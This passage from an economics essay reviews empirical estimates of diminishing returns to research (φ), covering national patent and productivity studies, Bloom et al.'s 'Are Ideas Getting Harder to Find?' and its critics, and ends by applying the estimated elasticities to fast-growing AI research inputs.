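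Ulku had no separate measure of knowledge and used the research stock to stand for both current effort and accumulated knowledge. A more favourable reading of the main result depends on the stock moving in step with both. Its coefficient would then be the sum of λ and φ, and a sum of 0.2 or even 0.5 would put φ well below one. But a stock that loses 20 percent a year mostly reflects recent budgets. When spending is steady, two thirds of it comes from the last five years. If a country froze its spending, its research stock would soon stop growing while its knowledge continued to accumulate, so the stock is a poor proxy for knowledge when the question is whether growth would last under constant spending.

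A footnote in Ulku's study gives much stronger support than the test of λ for the claim that research cannot sustain growth by itself. If the previous year's patents are used to measure the stock of knowledge, their coefficient is an estimate of φ. Ulku puts it at 0.3, with a range of 0.19 to 0.58 across the groups. If φ is 0.3 and research effort stays constant, growth that starts at 2 percent a year halves in about 71 years.

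On the same reading, the 0.545 from the worked example is also r, the returns to research, in large markets. Knowledge would then grow steadily at a little over half the growth rate of research effort. So even the evidence that best supports Ulku's conclusion implies a slowdown only if research effort stops growing fast enough.

I would not put much weight on 0.3 as a value for φ, however.

One year's patents are a poor measure of everything a country knows, and patenting can also persist because some research takes several years to yield a patent and large companies file at a steady pace out of habit. Ulku left out the obvious alternative, the patent stock, because it moves so closely with research that a regression could not have separated their effects. Bottazzi and Peri (2005), in *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation*, directly studied whether existing knowledge helps research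 enough to sustain growth, a question Ulku's study left open.

### How reliable the estimates are

The Arellano-Bond estimator suits data with few years and many countries, people or firms, as Roodman explains in *How to Do xtabond2*, a guide to the software. Ulku had many years (17) and few countries (5 to 19). Each extra year supplies more past values to use as instruments, so the number of instruments grows with the square of the number of years. In *A Note on the Theme of Too Many Instruments*, Roodman (2007) warns that a large set can fit the data too closely, so that the predictions reproduce the luck they were meant to remove and the estimates are biased.

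Ulku used the Sargan test to check whether the instruments were valid. A p-value near zero is a sign that they are not. For all 19 countries together the p-value was 0.00, so that regression failed the test. For the G-7 and large-market groups, which produced the main findings, it was 1.00, which is more likely a symptom of too many instruments than evidence that they are valid. With 17 years of data, a full set of instruments based on past patents alone would contain more than a hundred, and the G-7 group has only 70 observations. When there are too many instruments for the number of observations, a regression can hardly fail the test. Roodman describes the same weakness in the closely related Hansen test.

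The fixed-effects estimates, which do not depend on instruments, are also well below one. So it is fairly safe to say that patents rose less than proportionally with research, but the exact elasticity is uncertain.

The study's year effects also limit what it can show, because they remove changes shared by all countries in a given year. If ideas became harder to find everywhere between 1981 and 1997 because researchers had already made the easier discoveries, patents per unit of research would have fallen in every country at once, and the year effects would have absorbed the fall. Comparisons between countries can therefore show whether a country that increases its research gets ahead of the others, but they are much less informative about whether research is becoming less productive worldwide.

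Ulku's main caution is that patents and research spending are incomplete measures of innovation and research, so Ulku says the results should not count as a rejection of the growth models. For example, a company with twice the budget might attempt one ambitious invention instead of two modest ones, or keep more of its discoveries secret, and its patents would then increase less than its innovation.

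### What Ulku's later papers changed

In *R&D, innovation and output* (2007), Ulku expanded the sample to 41 countries, including Germany, and replaced the research stock with the share of researchers in the workforce, which is closer to what matters in Schumpeterian theory. In countries with large markets, a 1 percent increase in the share raised patents by 0.15 percent in the fixed-effects estimates and 0.20 percent in the dynamic estimates. No other group of countries had a significant result under both methods.

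Two of the 2004 findings did not hold. The lower-income group, which no longer included Australia, Britain, Canada or Italy, showed no effect of research on patents. The role of imports reversed. Under a new measure that combined manufacturing imports with the number of researchers, foreign know-how helped only the large markets, which had previously seemed not to need it.

Ulku also changed the interpretation, now identifying linearity in the knowledge stock as the crucial assumption for long-term growth and describing the results as strong support for the Schumpeterian models. But more researchers produce more patents in Jones's model as well, so an elasticity of 0.2 does not favour one theory over the other. In large markets, the coefficients on the previous year's patents are 0.71 with fixed effects and 0.51 in the dynamic estimates, still below the value of one needed for constant research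 effort to sustain growth.

*R&D, Innovation and Growth* (Ulku 2005) covers four manufacturing sectors in 17 OECD countries: chemicals, drugs and medical products, machinery and transport, and electrical goods and electronics. This time the regressions included the patent stock. Its elasticity, a direct estimate of φ, was about 0.95 in every sector. Research spending as a share of output had an elasticity between 0.5 and 1.4 when Ulku left out the patent stock. Including the patent stock reduced that elasticity to below 0.1 in every sector, and it was distinguishable from zero only in chemicals and electronics. In the published version, *R&D, innovation, and growth* (Ulku 2007), it was also distinguishable from zero in drugs and medicine.

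With a φ of 0.95 rather than 0.3, growth takes 1,000 years to halve instead of 71.

The higher figure partly reflects how the patent stock is calculated. A country that files 100 patents every year has a patent stock of 500, and one that files 1,000 has a stock of 5,000. Patents in this example are exactly proportional to the patent stock, even if nobody learns anything from old patents. In Ulku's data, the correlation between the two is at least 0.98 in every sector. A convincing estimate of φ would need a measure of knowledge that is not built from the same patents it is supposed to explain.

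## Other statistical studies of research stocks across countries

Two studies used similar data, the US patents of inventors in rich countries since 1973, to estimate the equation for new ideas, but reached different conclusions about φ. Porter and Stern (2000), in *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, estimated that φ is about one, as Romer had assumed. Bottazzi and Peri concluded that it is below one. The studies differ considerably on how knowledge builds up within a single country but much less on how it builds up worldwide, which matters more for whether technology keeps improving.

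### National knowledge and world knowledge

Porter and Stern studied 16 OECD countries from 1973 to 1993. They related the number of US patents each country's inventors received to its number of scientists and engineers three years earlier and its total US patents since 1970 (its patent stock). They used the same kinds of country and year controls as Ulku. Their main estimates are 0.48 for λ and 1.19 for φ. This value of φ is high enough that growth would speed up even with a constant number of researchers.

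They got much the same result when they wrote off 20 percent of the patent stock each year and when they used only post-1980 data. But their patent stock has the same flaw as Ulku's, because it is built from the patents it is supposed to explain.

The results depend even more on the controls for each year. The link between patents and the patent stock disappeared when Porter and Stern left these controls out. When they used a smooth time trend instead, patents fell by about 8 percent a year for a given number of researchers and patent stock. Something was making patents harder to get everywhere, and the year controls had absorbed its effect.

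Porter and Stern attribute this to other countries' discoveries. An invention has to be new to the world to earn a patent, so each foreign discovery "raises the bar". They added the patent stock of the rest of the world to the regression and found an elasticity below −1, while the elasticity for a country's own stock stayed above 0.9. Suppose that every country's stock grows by 1 percent. The domestic stock then raises patents by about 1 percent and the foreign stock lowers them by at least as much, so the two roughly cancel. On these estimates φ is about one for a country that gets ahead of the others, but closer to zero for the world. (The world's patent stock rises so smoothly that a regression can hardly separate it from the passage of time, so the second figure is very rough.)

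Porter and Stern also inferred each country's stock of knowledge from its total factor productivity instead of from patents. This gave 0.13 for φ divided by the elasticity of output to knowledge, so φ would be below 0.13 if that elasticity is below one. They attribute the low figure to the separate contribution of a country's capital stock, since research needs expensive equipment. They may be right, but an estimate that changes so much with the measure of knowledge is weak support for Romer's assumption.

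Even if φ is one, the effect on living standards may be small. In Porter and Stern's regressions, doubling a country's patent stock raises its total factor productivity by 5 to 22 percent. They conclude that ideas may be able to sustain growth indefinitely, but that the growth is modest.

### Research and knowledge that rise together

Research employment and patent stocks both rose for decades in most rich countries. Any two rising series will look related in a simple regression, even if neither affects the other, so Bottazzi and Peri used a stricter test called cointegration.

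The price of petrol in a town can drift a long way over the years without returning to any particular level. But if petrol becomes much more expensive in one town than in the next, drivers fill up in the cheaper town and the gap closes. The two prices are cointegrated, meaning that each drifts but some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same value. Two series that merely happen to rise over the same decades have no such combination.

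Bottazzi and Peri studied 15 OECD countries, including the United States, which together did about 90 percent of the world's research from 1973 to 1999. They measured research by the number of people employed in it, and knowledge by the stock of US patent applications, which they reduced by 10 percent a year. They gave more weight to patents that later inventors soon cited.

In Romer's model, growth should drift upwards along with research employment. If φ is below one, growth should instead keep returning to a steady rate, and the level of knowledge should follow the level of research effort. The data fit the second pattern. The tests clearly rejected a drift in the growth rate of knowledge, and seven of nine tests found that knowledge, research employment and foreign knowledge were cointegrated.

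In the basic version, a country with 1 percent more research employment eventually has a 0.79 percent larger stock of knowledge. A 1 percent increase in the rest of the world's knowledge adds 0.56 percent to that stock. The first figure is λ / (1 − φ), the returns to research for one country when knowledge elsewhere stays fixed. Calculating φ from it also requires a value for λ. If λ is about 0.5, as in Porter and Stern's estimates, φ is about 0.37.

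The return is higher when all countries expand their research together, because each also benefits from what the others find. If research effort grows at a rate n everywhere and knowledge at a rate g, then

g = 0.79n + 0.56g

and so g = 0.79n / (1 − 0.56), or about 1.8n. With λ at 0.5, that puts φ for the world at about 0.72. This is much higher than the figure for one country, but still low enough for growth to fade if research effort stopped rising.

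These estimates depend heavily on whether the regression includes a separate time trend for each country. When Bottazzi and Peri added these trends, the elasticity for research employment fell from 0.79 to 0.30 and the one for foreign knowledge from 0.56 to 0.17. With these lower elasticities, the same calculation puts φ for the world at about −0.4. A country's patents might rise steadily because its research does, or because its companies sell more in America and patent more of what they invent. Including the trends attributes all the steady growth to causes other than research, while omitting them attributes it to research. The correct attribution is probably somewhere in between, which leaves a wide range for φ, all of it below one.

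The two studies also disagree about whether foreign knowledge helps or hinders. The answer may depend partly on which countries are catching up. In Bottazzi and Peri's eight smaller research economies, a 1 percent increase in the knowledge of the G7 countries raised domestic knowledge by 0.75 percent, and the countries' own research had no clear effect. In the G7, a 1 percent increase in a country's own research raised domestic knowledge by 0.70 percent, and knowledge from the smaller countries had a negative effect, which Bottazzi and Peri call puzzling. Ulku also found clear effects of domestic research mainly in large markets.

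### Productivity instead of patents

Some economists relate research directly to total factor productivity, without using patents. *R&D and Productivity Growth* (Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2001) did this for 16 OECD countries from 1980 to 1998. In the long run, 1 percent more business research was associated with 0.13 percent higher productivity. The figure was 0.17 percent for public research and 0.44 percent for research in other countries.

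If all three rose by 1 percent, productivity would rise by 0.74 percent. If productivity is the measure of knowledge, 0.74 is an estimate of r, and with λ at 0.5 it implies a φ of about 0.3. More than half of the total comes from foreign research, the part most likely to pick up unrelated worldwide trends. Foreign research had a larger effect in countries that did a lot of business research, which suggests that a country needs its own researchers to use discoveries made elsewhere.

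| Study | Countries and years | Measure of output | Elasticity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Stern | 16, 1973–1993 | US patents | 0.48 for researchers (λ) | About 1 for one country, near 0 for the world |
| Bottazzi and Peri | 15, 1973–1999 | Stock of US patents | 0.30 to 0.79 for research employment (r for one country) | About −0.4 to 0.7 for the world, if λ is 0.5 |
| Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie | 16, 1980–1998 | Total factor productivity | 0.13 business, 0.17 public, 0.44 foreign | About 0.3 for the world, if λ is 0.5 |

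Economists at the OECD later studied which government policies encourage innovation, a question that does not require an estimate of φ. Jaumotte and Pain (2005), in *Innovation in the Business Sector*, found that countries with more research, in companies or in public institutions, later had more patents. Their companion paper, *From Ideas to Development*, which covers 20 countries from 1982 to 2001, found that the supply of researchers responds only slowly to higher pay, so a bigger research budget goes partly into raising salaries, at least for some years. Studies that measure research by spending can therefore find lower returns than studies that count researchers, even if each researcher is as productive as before.

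Westmore (2013), in *Innovation and Growth*, extended this work to 2008 for 19 countries. Business research and patent stocks were both associated with faster productivity growth. Yet even leaving out the financial crisis, productivity grew more slowly after 2000 than in the 1990s in 17 of the 19 countries, and in many of them research and patent stocks were still rising. This could mean that returns to research were falling, but Westmore also points to regulation and trade barriers, which affect how quickly companies take up new ideas.

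### Jones's theory against the Schumpeterian one

Bottazzi and Peri present their results as evidence for semi-endogenous growth. The results are good evidence against Romer's original model, but the Schumpeterian theory also allows steady growth while research effort rises.

Testing the two theories against each other requires checking what happens to research when growth is steady. In Jones's model, the level of productivity should follow the level of research effort, while in the Schumpeterian model, growth should follow research effort per product. Nobody has a reliable count of products, so economists usually divide research by the size of the economy or the workforce. By that measure, steady growth in the Schumpeterian model should go with a steady share of resources in research.

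Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt ran tests of this kind on American data in 2007, and Jakob Madsen did so for a group of OECD countries in 2008. Both studies favoured the Schumpeterian theory.

The dispute is not settled, partly because the answer depends on how one measures the share. Ha and Howitt emphasised research spending as a share of national income. If the right measure is the share of workers in research, the theory fits the evidence less well, because that share rose for decades in America without faster growth. Both theories also allow for long periods in which growth moves towards its steady rate, and a few decades of data may cover little more than such a period.

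### High rates of return and low elasticities

Governments often justify research spending by its high rate of return, which may seem inconsistent with elasticities of 0.1 or 0.2. The rate of return is the extra output per year from one more dollar of research stock, whereas the elasticity compares percentages. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, give the relation between them:

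elasticity = rate of return × (research stock / yearly output)

A research stock is usually small compared with the economy, so the rate of return can be high even when the elasticity is low. For example, a country might have a yearly output of $1,000 billion, a research stock of $150 billion and an elasticity of 0.075. Increasing the stock by 1 percent costs $1.5 billion and raises output by 0.075 percent, or $0.75 billion a year. The rate of return is therefore 50 percent a year. The table shows what happens if the country keeps doubling its research stock and nothing else changes.

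| Research stock ($ billion) | Yearly output ($ billion) | Return on the next dollar | Return after 15% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,000 | 50% | 35% |
| 300 | 1,053 | 26% | 11% |
| 600 | 1,110 | 14% | −1% |

A high rate of return is a reason to do more research now, but it isn't evidence that growth will last. In this example, the country would clearly gain from more research at the start, although doubling the stock raises output by only about 5 percent. By the second doubling, the next dollar of research returns less than it loses to depreciation. If the country had only replaced what it lost each year, its stock would have stayed at $150 billion and research would have added nothing to growth, even with a return of 50 percent.

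Hall and colleagues also warn that the rate of return is not a "scientific constant". It depends on what companies and their competitors do and on the state of the economy, so there is no reason to expect the same figure in another decade or industry.

The published figures are probably too high as well. *R&D investment, productivity and rates of return* (Ugur, Solomon and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis that combined 1,262 estimates from 64 studies of companies and industries in OECD countries. The average elasticity and the average rate of return were both positive, but smaller than earlier reviews had found. Those reviews had generally taken one preferred estimate from each study, and researchers and journals tend to prefer striking results. The meta-analysis greatly strengthens the case that research raises output, but it does not measure the effect of old ideas on new ones, so it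 cannot be used to estimate φ.

### Why φ remains uncertain

The national studies have several problems in common, and more countries would not solve all of them.

Successful innovation can lead to more research as well as result from it. In Bottazzi and Peri's estimates, an unexpected rise in American patenting increases research employment in the United States and abroad, with the largest effect after five to ten years. Cointegration methods can allow for this feedback when the series are long, but Bottazzi and Peri had only 26 years of data. An increase in American research employment also had its strongest effect on knowledge after five to ten years, so a regression with a lag of two or three years may miss part of the effect.

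Separating the effect of research from everything else that changes over time is harder still. Hall and colleagues consider this effectively impossible for a single country. With many countries, economists can remove the changes that all of them share, as Ulku's study does, but then they can't detect a worldwide fall in research productivity. If they leave the shared changes in, they may credit or blame research for unrelated changes. Spillovers between countries make this worse, because foreign knowledge is both a possible cause of domestic innovation and one of the trends they want to remove.

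Finally, 20 or 30 years of data are too few to tell a φ of 0.9 from a φ of one. Suppose that research effort stays constant and knowledge starts out growing at 2 percent a year. After 26 years, it would still be growing at 2 percent if φ were one, and at 1.9 percent if φ were 0.9. Ordinary fluctuations in growth are many times larger than that difference. Porter and Stern's estimates of φ ranged from just over 0.8 to 1.19 depending on which controls they used for countries and years, so the choice of controls alone can move the estimate from below one to above it.

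Whether this matters for a forecast depends on how fast the technology is improving. The table uses the formula for constant research effort and sets the initial level of knowledge to one.

| Initial growth | φ | Growth after 50 years | Level after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | About 22,000 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 10% | About 1,000 |
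| 20% | 0.5 | 3.3% | 36 |

For a national economy that grows by 2 percent a year, a value of 0.9 instead of one leaves knowledge about 5 percent lower after 50 years. For a technology that improves by 20 percent a year, the same difference halves the growth rate and leaves the final level at less than a twentieth of what it would otherwise be.

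## Research productivity in single technologies and the OECD review

Economists have not been able to settle the dispute between Jones's theory and the Schumpeterian one with national statistics because of the problem of counting products. Studies of a single technology avoid that problem. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, says this motivated the best-known study of the question, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Jones wrote with Bloom and two other economists (2020). They found rising research effort and falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked.

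Clancy reviewed this work and the responses to it in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, written for the OECD's 2023 volume *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. Clancy found considerable agreement about what the data show. Most of the dispute is over whether the data mean that ideas are getting harder to find.

### Counting effective researchers

To calculate research productivity, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the yearly pay of a skilled worker. In Clancy's illustration, which uses inflation-adjusted dollars, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. This number differs from a headcount because some of the money buys equipment and materials.

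Dividing research spending by pay matters because pay rises with technology. Suppose Romer were right and a fixed number of researchers kept technology growing by 2 percent a year. Their salaries would rise too, and so would the research budget. Growth per dollar would fall every year even though the researchers were as productive as ever, while growth per effective researcher would stay constant. The method also partly adjusts for talent. If an industry runs out of brilliant researchers and hires less talented ones at lower pay, each new hire counts for less.

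### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of roughly 35 percent a year. In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research behind this growth by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They treated the growth of chip density as constant, so each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

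The estimated increase in research depends on which research is counted. About 75 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8 percent were by 2010. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the semiconductor share of each company's research, the increase was eightfold. Under a broader definition, it was 26-fold. Intel's own research grew 347-fold, mostly because the company did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also set λ to one, which makes no allowance for duplicated work. With a λ of three quarters, an 18-fold increase in researchers would count as about a ninefold increase.

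The table gives the results for chips and some of the other cases.

| Case | Years | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
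| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| 469 listed companies, sales | Three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Cotton is the clearest exception. Its research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year when Bloom and colleagues included research on pesticides and herbicides, but fell when they counted only seed research.

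"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity for drugs as new approvals per effective researcher, and for diseases as years of life saved per published clinical trial or per publication of any kind. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then much less so. In 1985, each trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and in 2006 with just over one. Productivity in a field can evidently rise before it falls, so early data from a young technology may suggest the wrong long-run trend.

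The figures for companies are weaker evidence. Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, employment, stock-market value and sales per worker as proxies for innovation, and left out decades in which a company shrank. Clancy notes that a company can do better on these measures by entering a larger market with the same technology. About 12 percent of the 469 companies in the table became more productive at research.

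For the US economy, most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At that pace, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

### Why chips have the mildest diminishing returns

Diminishing returns to research are less severe in chips than in the American economy as a whole, even though research productivity has fallen faster in chips (6.8 percent a year, compared with a little over 5 percent).

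The fall in research productivity has to be compared with the progress made over the same period. Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly fall by the technology's yearly growth. For chips, that is 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. For the economy, which grew by about 1.5 percent a year, the ratio is 3.4. If λ is one, this ratio equals 1 − φ, so φ is about 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the economy. The returns to research, r, are about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy.

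Research productivity in chips fell so quickly because research effort grew so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that better chips are useful in so many products that companies kept paying for them even as each doubling became more expensive. At the other extreme, the ratio for corn is between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on how research is measured. People who study AI have since calculated the same kind of ratio for software.

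Progress in chips would soon slow if research effort stopped growing, despite the high returns to research. The formula for constant research effort implies that growth would halve after 1 / (0.2 × 0.35) years, or about 14. Growth in the wider economy would take about 20 years to halve, despite much worse returns, because it starts at a much lower rate.

### Clancy's review for the OECD

Clancy's main finding is that, with few exceptions, progress at a constant percentage rate takes more and more research. The review covers the cases in Bloom and colleagues' study and adds evidence from other countries and from science itself.

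Boeing and Hünermund repeated the company calculations for China and Germany, using the same measures of success. In both countries, companies needed more and more research for the same percentage increase in those measures. Miyagawa and Ishikawa, in a 2019 study for the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry in Tokyo, compared productivity growth with research in a range of countries and industries from 1996 to 2015. Research productivity generally fell, although it rose in some cases. These studies make it less likely that the decline is unique to American companies or statistics, but the Tokyo study covers only 20 years.

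The evidence on science is more mixed. The number of papers per author was stable through the twentieth century and has risen slightly since, but a paper today may contribute less. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years. The share is now closer to half. Scientists also cite recent work less than they did in the 1960s. Each of these changes could have a cause other than papers contributing less, such as a longer wait for the prize, so they support the main finding only weakly.

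Several of the exceptions come from earlier periods. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles, as a rough measure of how many ideas scientists were working on. The count grew from 1900 until about 2005 and has fallen since. Cauwels and Sornette counted celebrated physicists and life scientists as a share of the population, and found that it rose from 1750 to about 1950 and then fell.

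Clancy warns against concluding that technology has stagnated since the 1970s. Research effort has risen, which has offset at least part of the fall in research productivity. In chips, rising effort offset the entire fall for four decades.

Growth in the number of researchers may offset less of the decline in research productivity in future. Jones reports that the number of American researchers grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. The worldwide rate barely changed.

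### Bushels and percentages

Clancy uses American corn to explain the dispute. Between 1980 and 2008, total US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That was growth of 1.5 percent in 1980, when an acre produced roughly 100 bushels, but only 1.0 percent by 2008, when it produced about 150.

Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas had become harder to find, because the same research produced a lower growth rate. But the same research would still have added as many bushels a year as before, so φ would be zero in the equation for new ideas. To keep growth at 1.5 percent in 2008, yields would have had to rise by 2.25 bushels a year, which would have taken 50 percent more researchers at the old rate of bushels per researcher.

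Estimates of research productivity in chips depend heavily on the measure used. In the 2021 essay *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate that the yearly increase in transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if it adds a fixed percentage. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early draft of the Bloom et al. study, makes the same objection, that after 25 doublings it is hardly surprising that one more takes extra people.

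Guzey and colleagues also object that the measure of progress changes from case to case. Bloom and colleagues measured growth in percentages for crop yields but in years for life expectancy, reasoning that life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years. But crop yields also rose by a steady amount each year. Guzey and colleagues find it plausible that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. If so, medical research was about 1.2 times as productive in 2006 as in 1975.

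Bloom and colleagues replied in an appendix to the essay that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards, and they had already conceded in the paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. They added that linear progress strengthens their case when research effort is rising.

The reply is convincing for corn. Clancy's example uses all agricultural research, which was flat, but research aimed at corn yields rose between 5-fold and 23-fold from 1969 to 2009. If the yearly gain in bushels stayed level, the gain per researcher fell by the same factor, and there is a decline whether yield growth is measured in bushels or percentages. For chips, the critics are right that the 18-fold figure doesn't measure ideas in the everyday sense. It does show whether a fixed research effort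 could have kept density doubling every two years, which is more useful for forecasting a growth rate.

### New technologies in place of old ones

Progress in one technology may slow while progress in general does not, because inventors move on to other technologies, as when they built cars instead of breeding faster horses. Guzey and colleagues point out that economists of an earlier century would have had to study gears or vacuum tubes, and would have learned little about computing from either. They also quote an interview in which Bloom said that individual fields obviously slow down and that the real question is whether enough new fields appear.

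This objection limits what anyone can conclude from Moore's law. Even chip research has aims other than transistor density. Kressel, in another chapter of the OECD volume, argues that much research now goes into energy efficiency and other features, and that overall progress remains robust. Some of the extra researchers therefore produced improvements that transistor density doesn't measure.

Bloom and colleagues answer with broader measures. Medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, yet saving a year of life still takes more research than it used to. Companies' sales also grow less per researcher than they once did, even though companies can switch to more promising products. And the figures for the whole economy should include the benefits of every new technology. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research into entirely new products could be as productive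 as ever if all the additional researchers had gone into improving old ones. They think this unlikely, since a growing population should supply more researchers of both kinds.

### Weak measures

The economy-wide result depends on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues consider useless as a measure of innovation. It fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields grew by 16 percent and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its income per person had doubled. Productivity statistics also largely leave out free services such as internet search and Wikipedia.

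These are good reasons to distrust the measure over a decade or for a single country. They weaken the 41-fold figure less, because most of it comes from the growth of research. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth in the 2000s would have had to be 23 times as fast as in the 1930s. Even if growth in the 1930s had been only 1 percent a year, that would mean 23 percent a year in the 2000s. It is very hard to believe that the statistics missed that much growth, even allowing for the value of free internet services.

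The measure of research effort also has problems. Guzey and colleagues show how four assumptions could reverse the result for chips. First, they count only semiconductor research, which reduces the 18-fold rise in effort to eightfold. They then suppose that half of this research was for other uses, such as solar cells. They also suppose that the average researcher became a quarter as productive because the best engineers had left for software companies, and that older companies became half as effective. Under these assumptions, ideas for chips would have become twice as easy to find.

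Guzey and colleagues themselves call it implausible that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. They offer the exercise as a test of how fragile the figure is, and it does show that the factor could be well below 18. Most of the reduction comes from the assumption about talent. Bloom and colleagues already correct for some of the difference in talent by using salaries, but the correction is incomplete because pay varies less than ability. For example, Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned only about 1.2 times the average graduate's income as an engineer in 1976. If companies have grown bureaucratic, as the last assumption holds, research really has become less productive, though not because fewer ideas are left.

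### Nature or institutions

Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) develops that argument. Research productivity may be falling because the easiest discoveries have already been made, which is the usual explanation, or because researchers have become worse at making them. Academic scientists compete for citations, which may reward work that is neither useful nor true, and by some estimates they spend nearly half their time on grant applications. High housing costs keep people out of the cities where inventors learn most from each other. Clancy adds two other possible causes, an ageing scientific workforce and companies doing less basic research, but leaves the question open.

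Bloom and colleagues mention a further possibility, that established companies now do more "defensive" research to protect their position in the market.

Their data cannot separate these causes from nature, because the method yields only a ratio of growth to effort. Companies did the chip research in the study, so grant applications and academic careers can explain little of that decline. They could explain more of the decline in medicine, which depends much more on universities. The cause matters for a forecast because a government can reform its institutions, but nobody can make a past discovery again. If institutions are responsible for much of the fall, then φ is higher than the ratios for crops and the whole economy imply, and growth under better institutions would fade more slowly.

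### Patents and growth in American companies

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth, so anything else that holds growth down will look like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025) tested separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. They linked US Census Bureau records of all private companies with employees to patents granted between 1977 and 2021.

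Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. In the 2025 version, the increase was about 50 percent since 1977, according to the magazine Asterisk, though the data were too variable to rule out no change. The elasticity of a company's patents with respect to its own research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The researchers also tested for a general decline in patenting after accounting for research, and found a significant one in only 2 of 18 versions of the test.

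The patents do not seem to have become trivial either. The researchers count a patent as a breakthrough if its text is unlike earlier patents and similar to later ones. Companies produced about three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. Among companies listed on the stock market, patents per research dollar fell, but breakthroughs per research dollar rose. Bloom and colleagues studied listed companies, whose share of patents has shrunk.

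Fort and colleagues found that companies whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. But the growth that companies shared after allowing for their patents declined, especially after 2002. Goldschlag and Ozimek, in an article for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, suggest several causes: new methods spread more slowly from leading companies to the rest, slower workforce growth has meant fewer start-ups, and large companies use political connections to hold off competitors. They conclude that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom.

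Asterisk makes a similar case using stock market data. Share prices rise less than they used to when companies receive patents, which could mean either that markets reward good inventions less or that the inventions are worth less. This evidence does not favour one explanation over the other.

The study seriously challenges the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but it leaves two gaps. Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the unpatented ones may matter more for growth. The researchers also say companies may now gain less from one another's ideas. That would appear in their results as a general drag on growth, even though it came from the ideas themselves.

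The results are also easier to reconcile with those of Bloom and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. Fort and colleagues relate growth in sales per worker to percentage growth in a company's patent stock, and a company must gain more patents each year to sustain that percentage growth. In their data, the growth in sales per worker predicted from patents stayed fairly level over four decades while inflation-adjusted research spending tripled.

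## What carries over from national economies to AI research

Economic studies of innovation cover patents, crops, chips and whole countries. In nearly all of these cases, people did the research, and the amount of research mostly grew by less than 10 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs in AI grow roughly threefold a year, and AI systems already do some of the work. A forecaster therefore has to separate the findings that hold however fast research grows from those that depend on slow growth and human researchers.

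### Ulku's elasticities applied to AI

Suppose Ulku's elasticities for large-market countries, 0.231 at first and 0.545 in the long run, also hold for AI. If research spending triples every year, the research stock soon triples every year too. The yearly flow of new ideas then grows by about 29 percent in the first year (3^0.231 ≈ 1.29). As the delayed effects build up, its growth rate rises towards about 82 percent a year (3^0.545 ≈ 1.82). The table repeats the calculation for slower growth in research.

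| Yearly growth of the research stock | Growth of new ideas in the first year | Yearly growth of new ideas in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 100% | 17% | 46% |
| 200% (tripling) | 29% | 82% |

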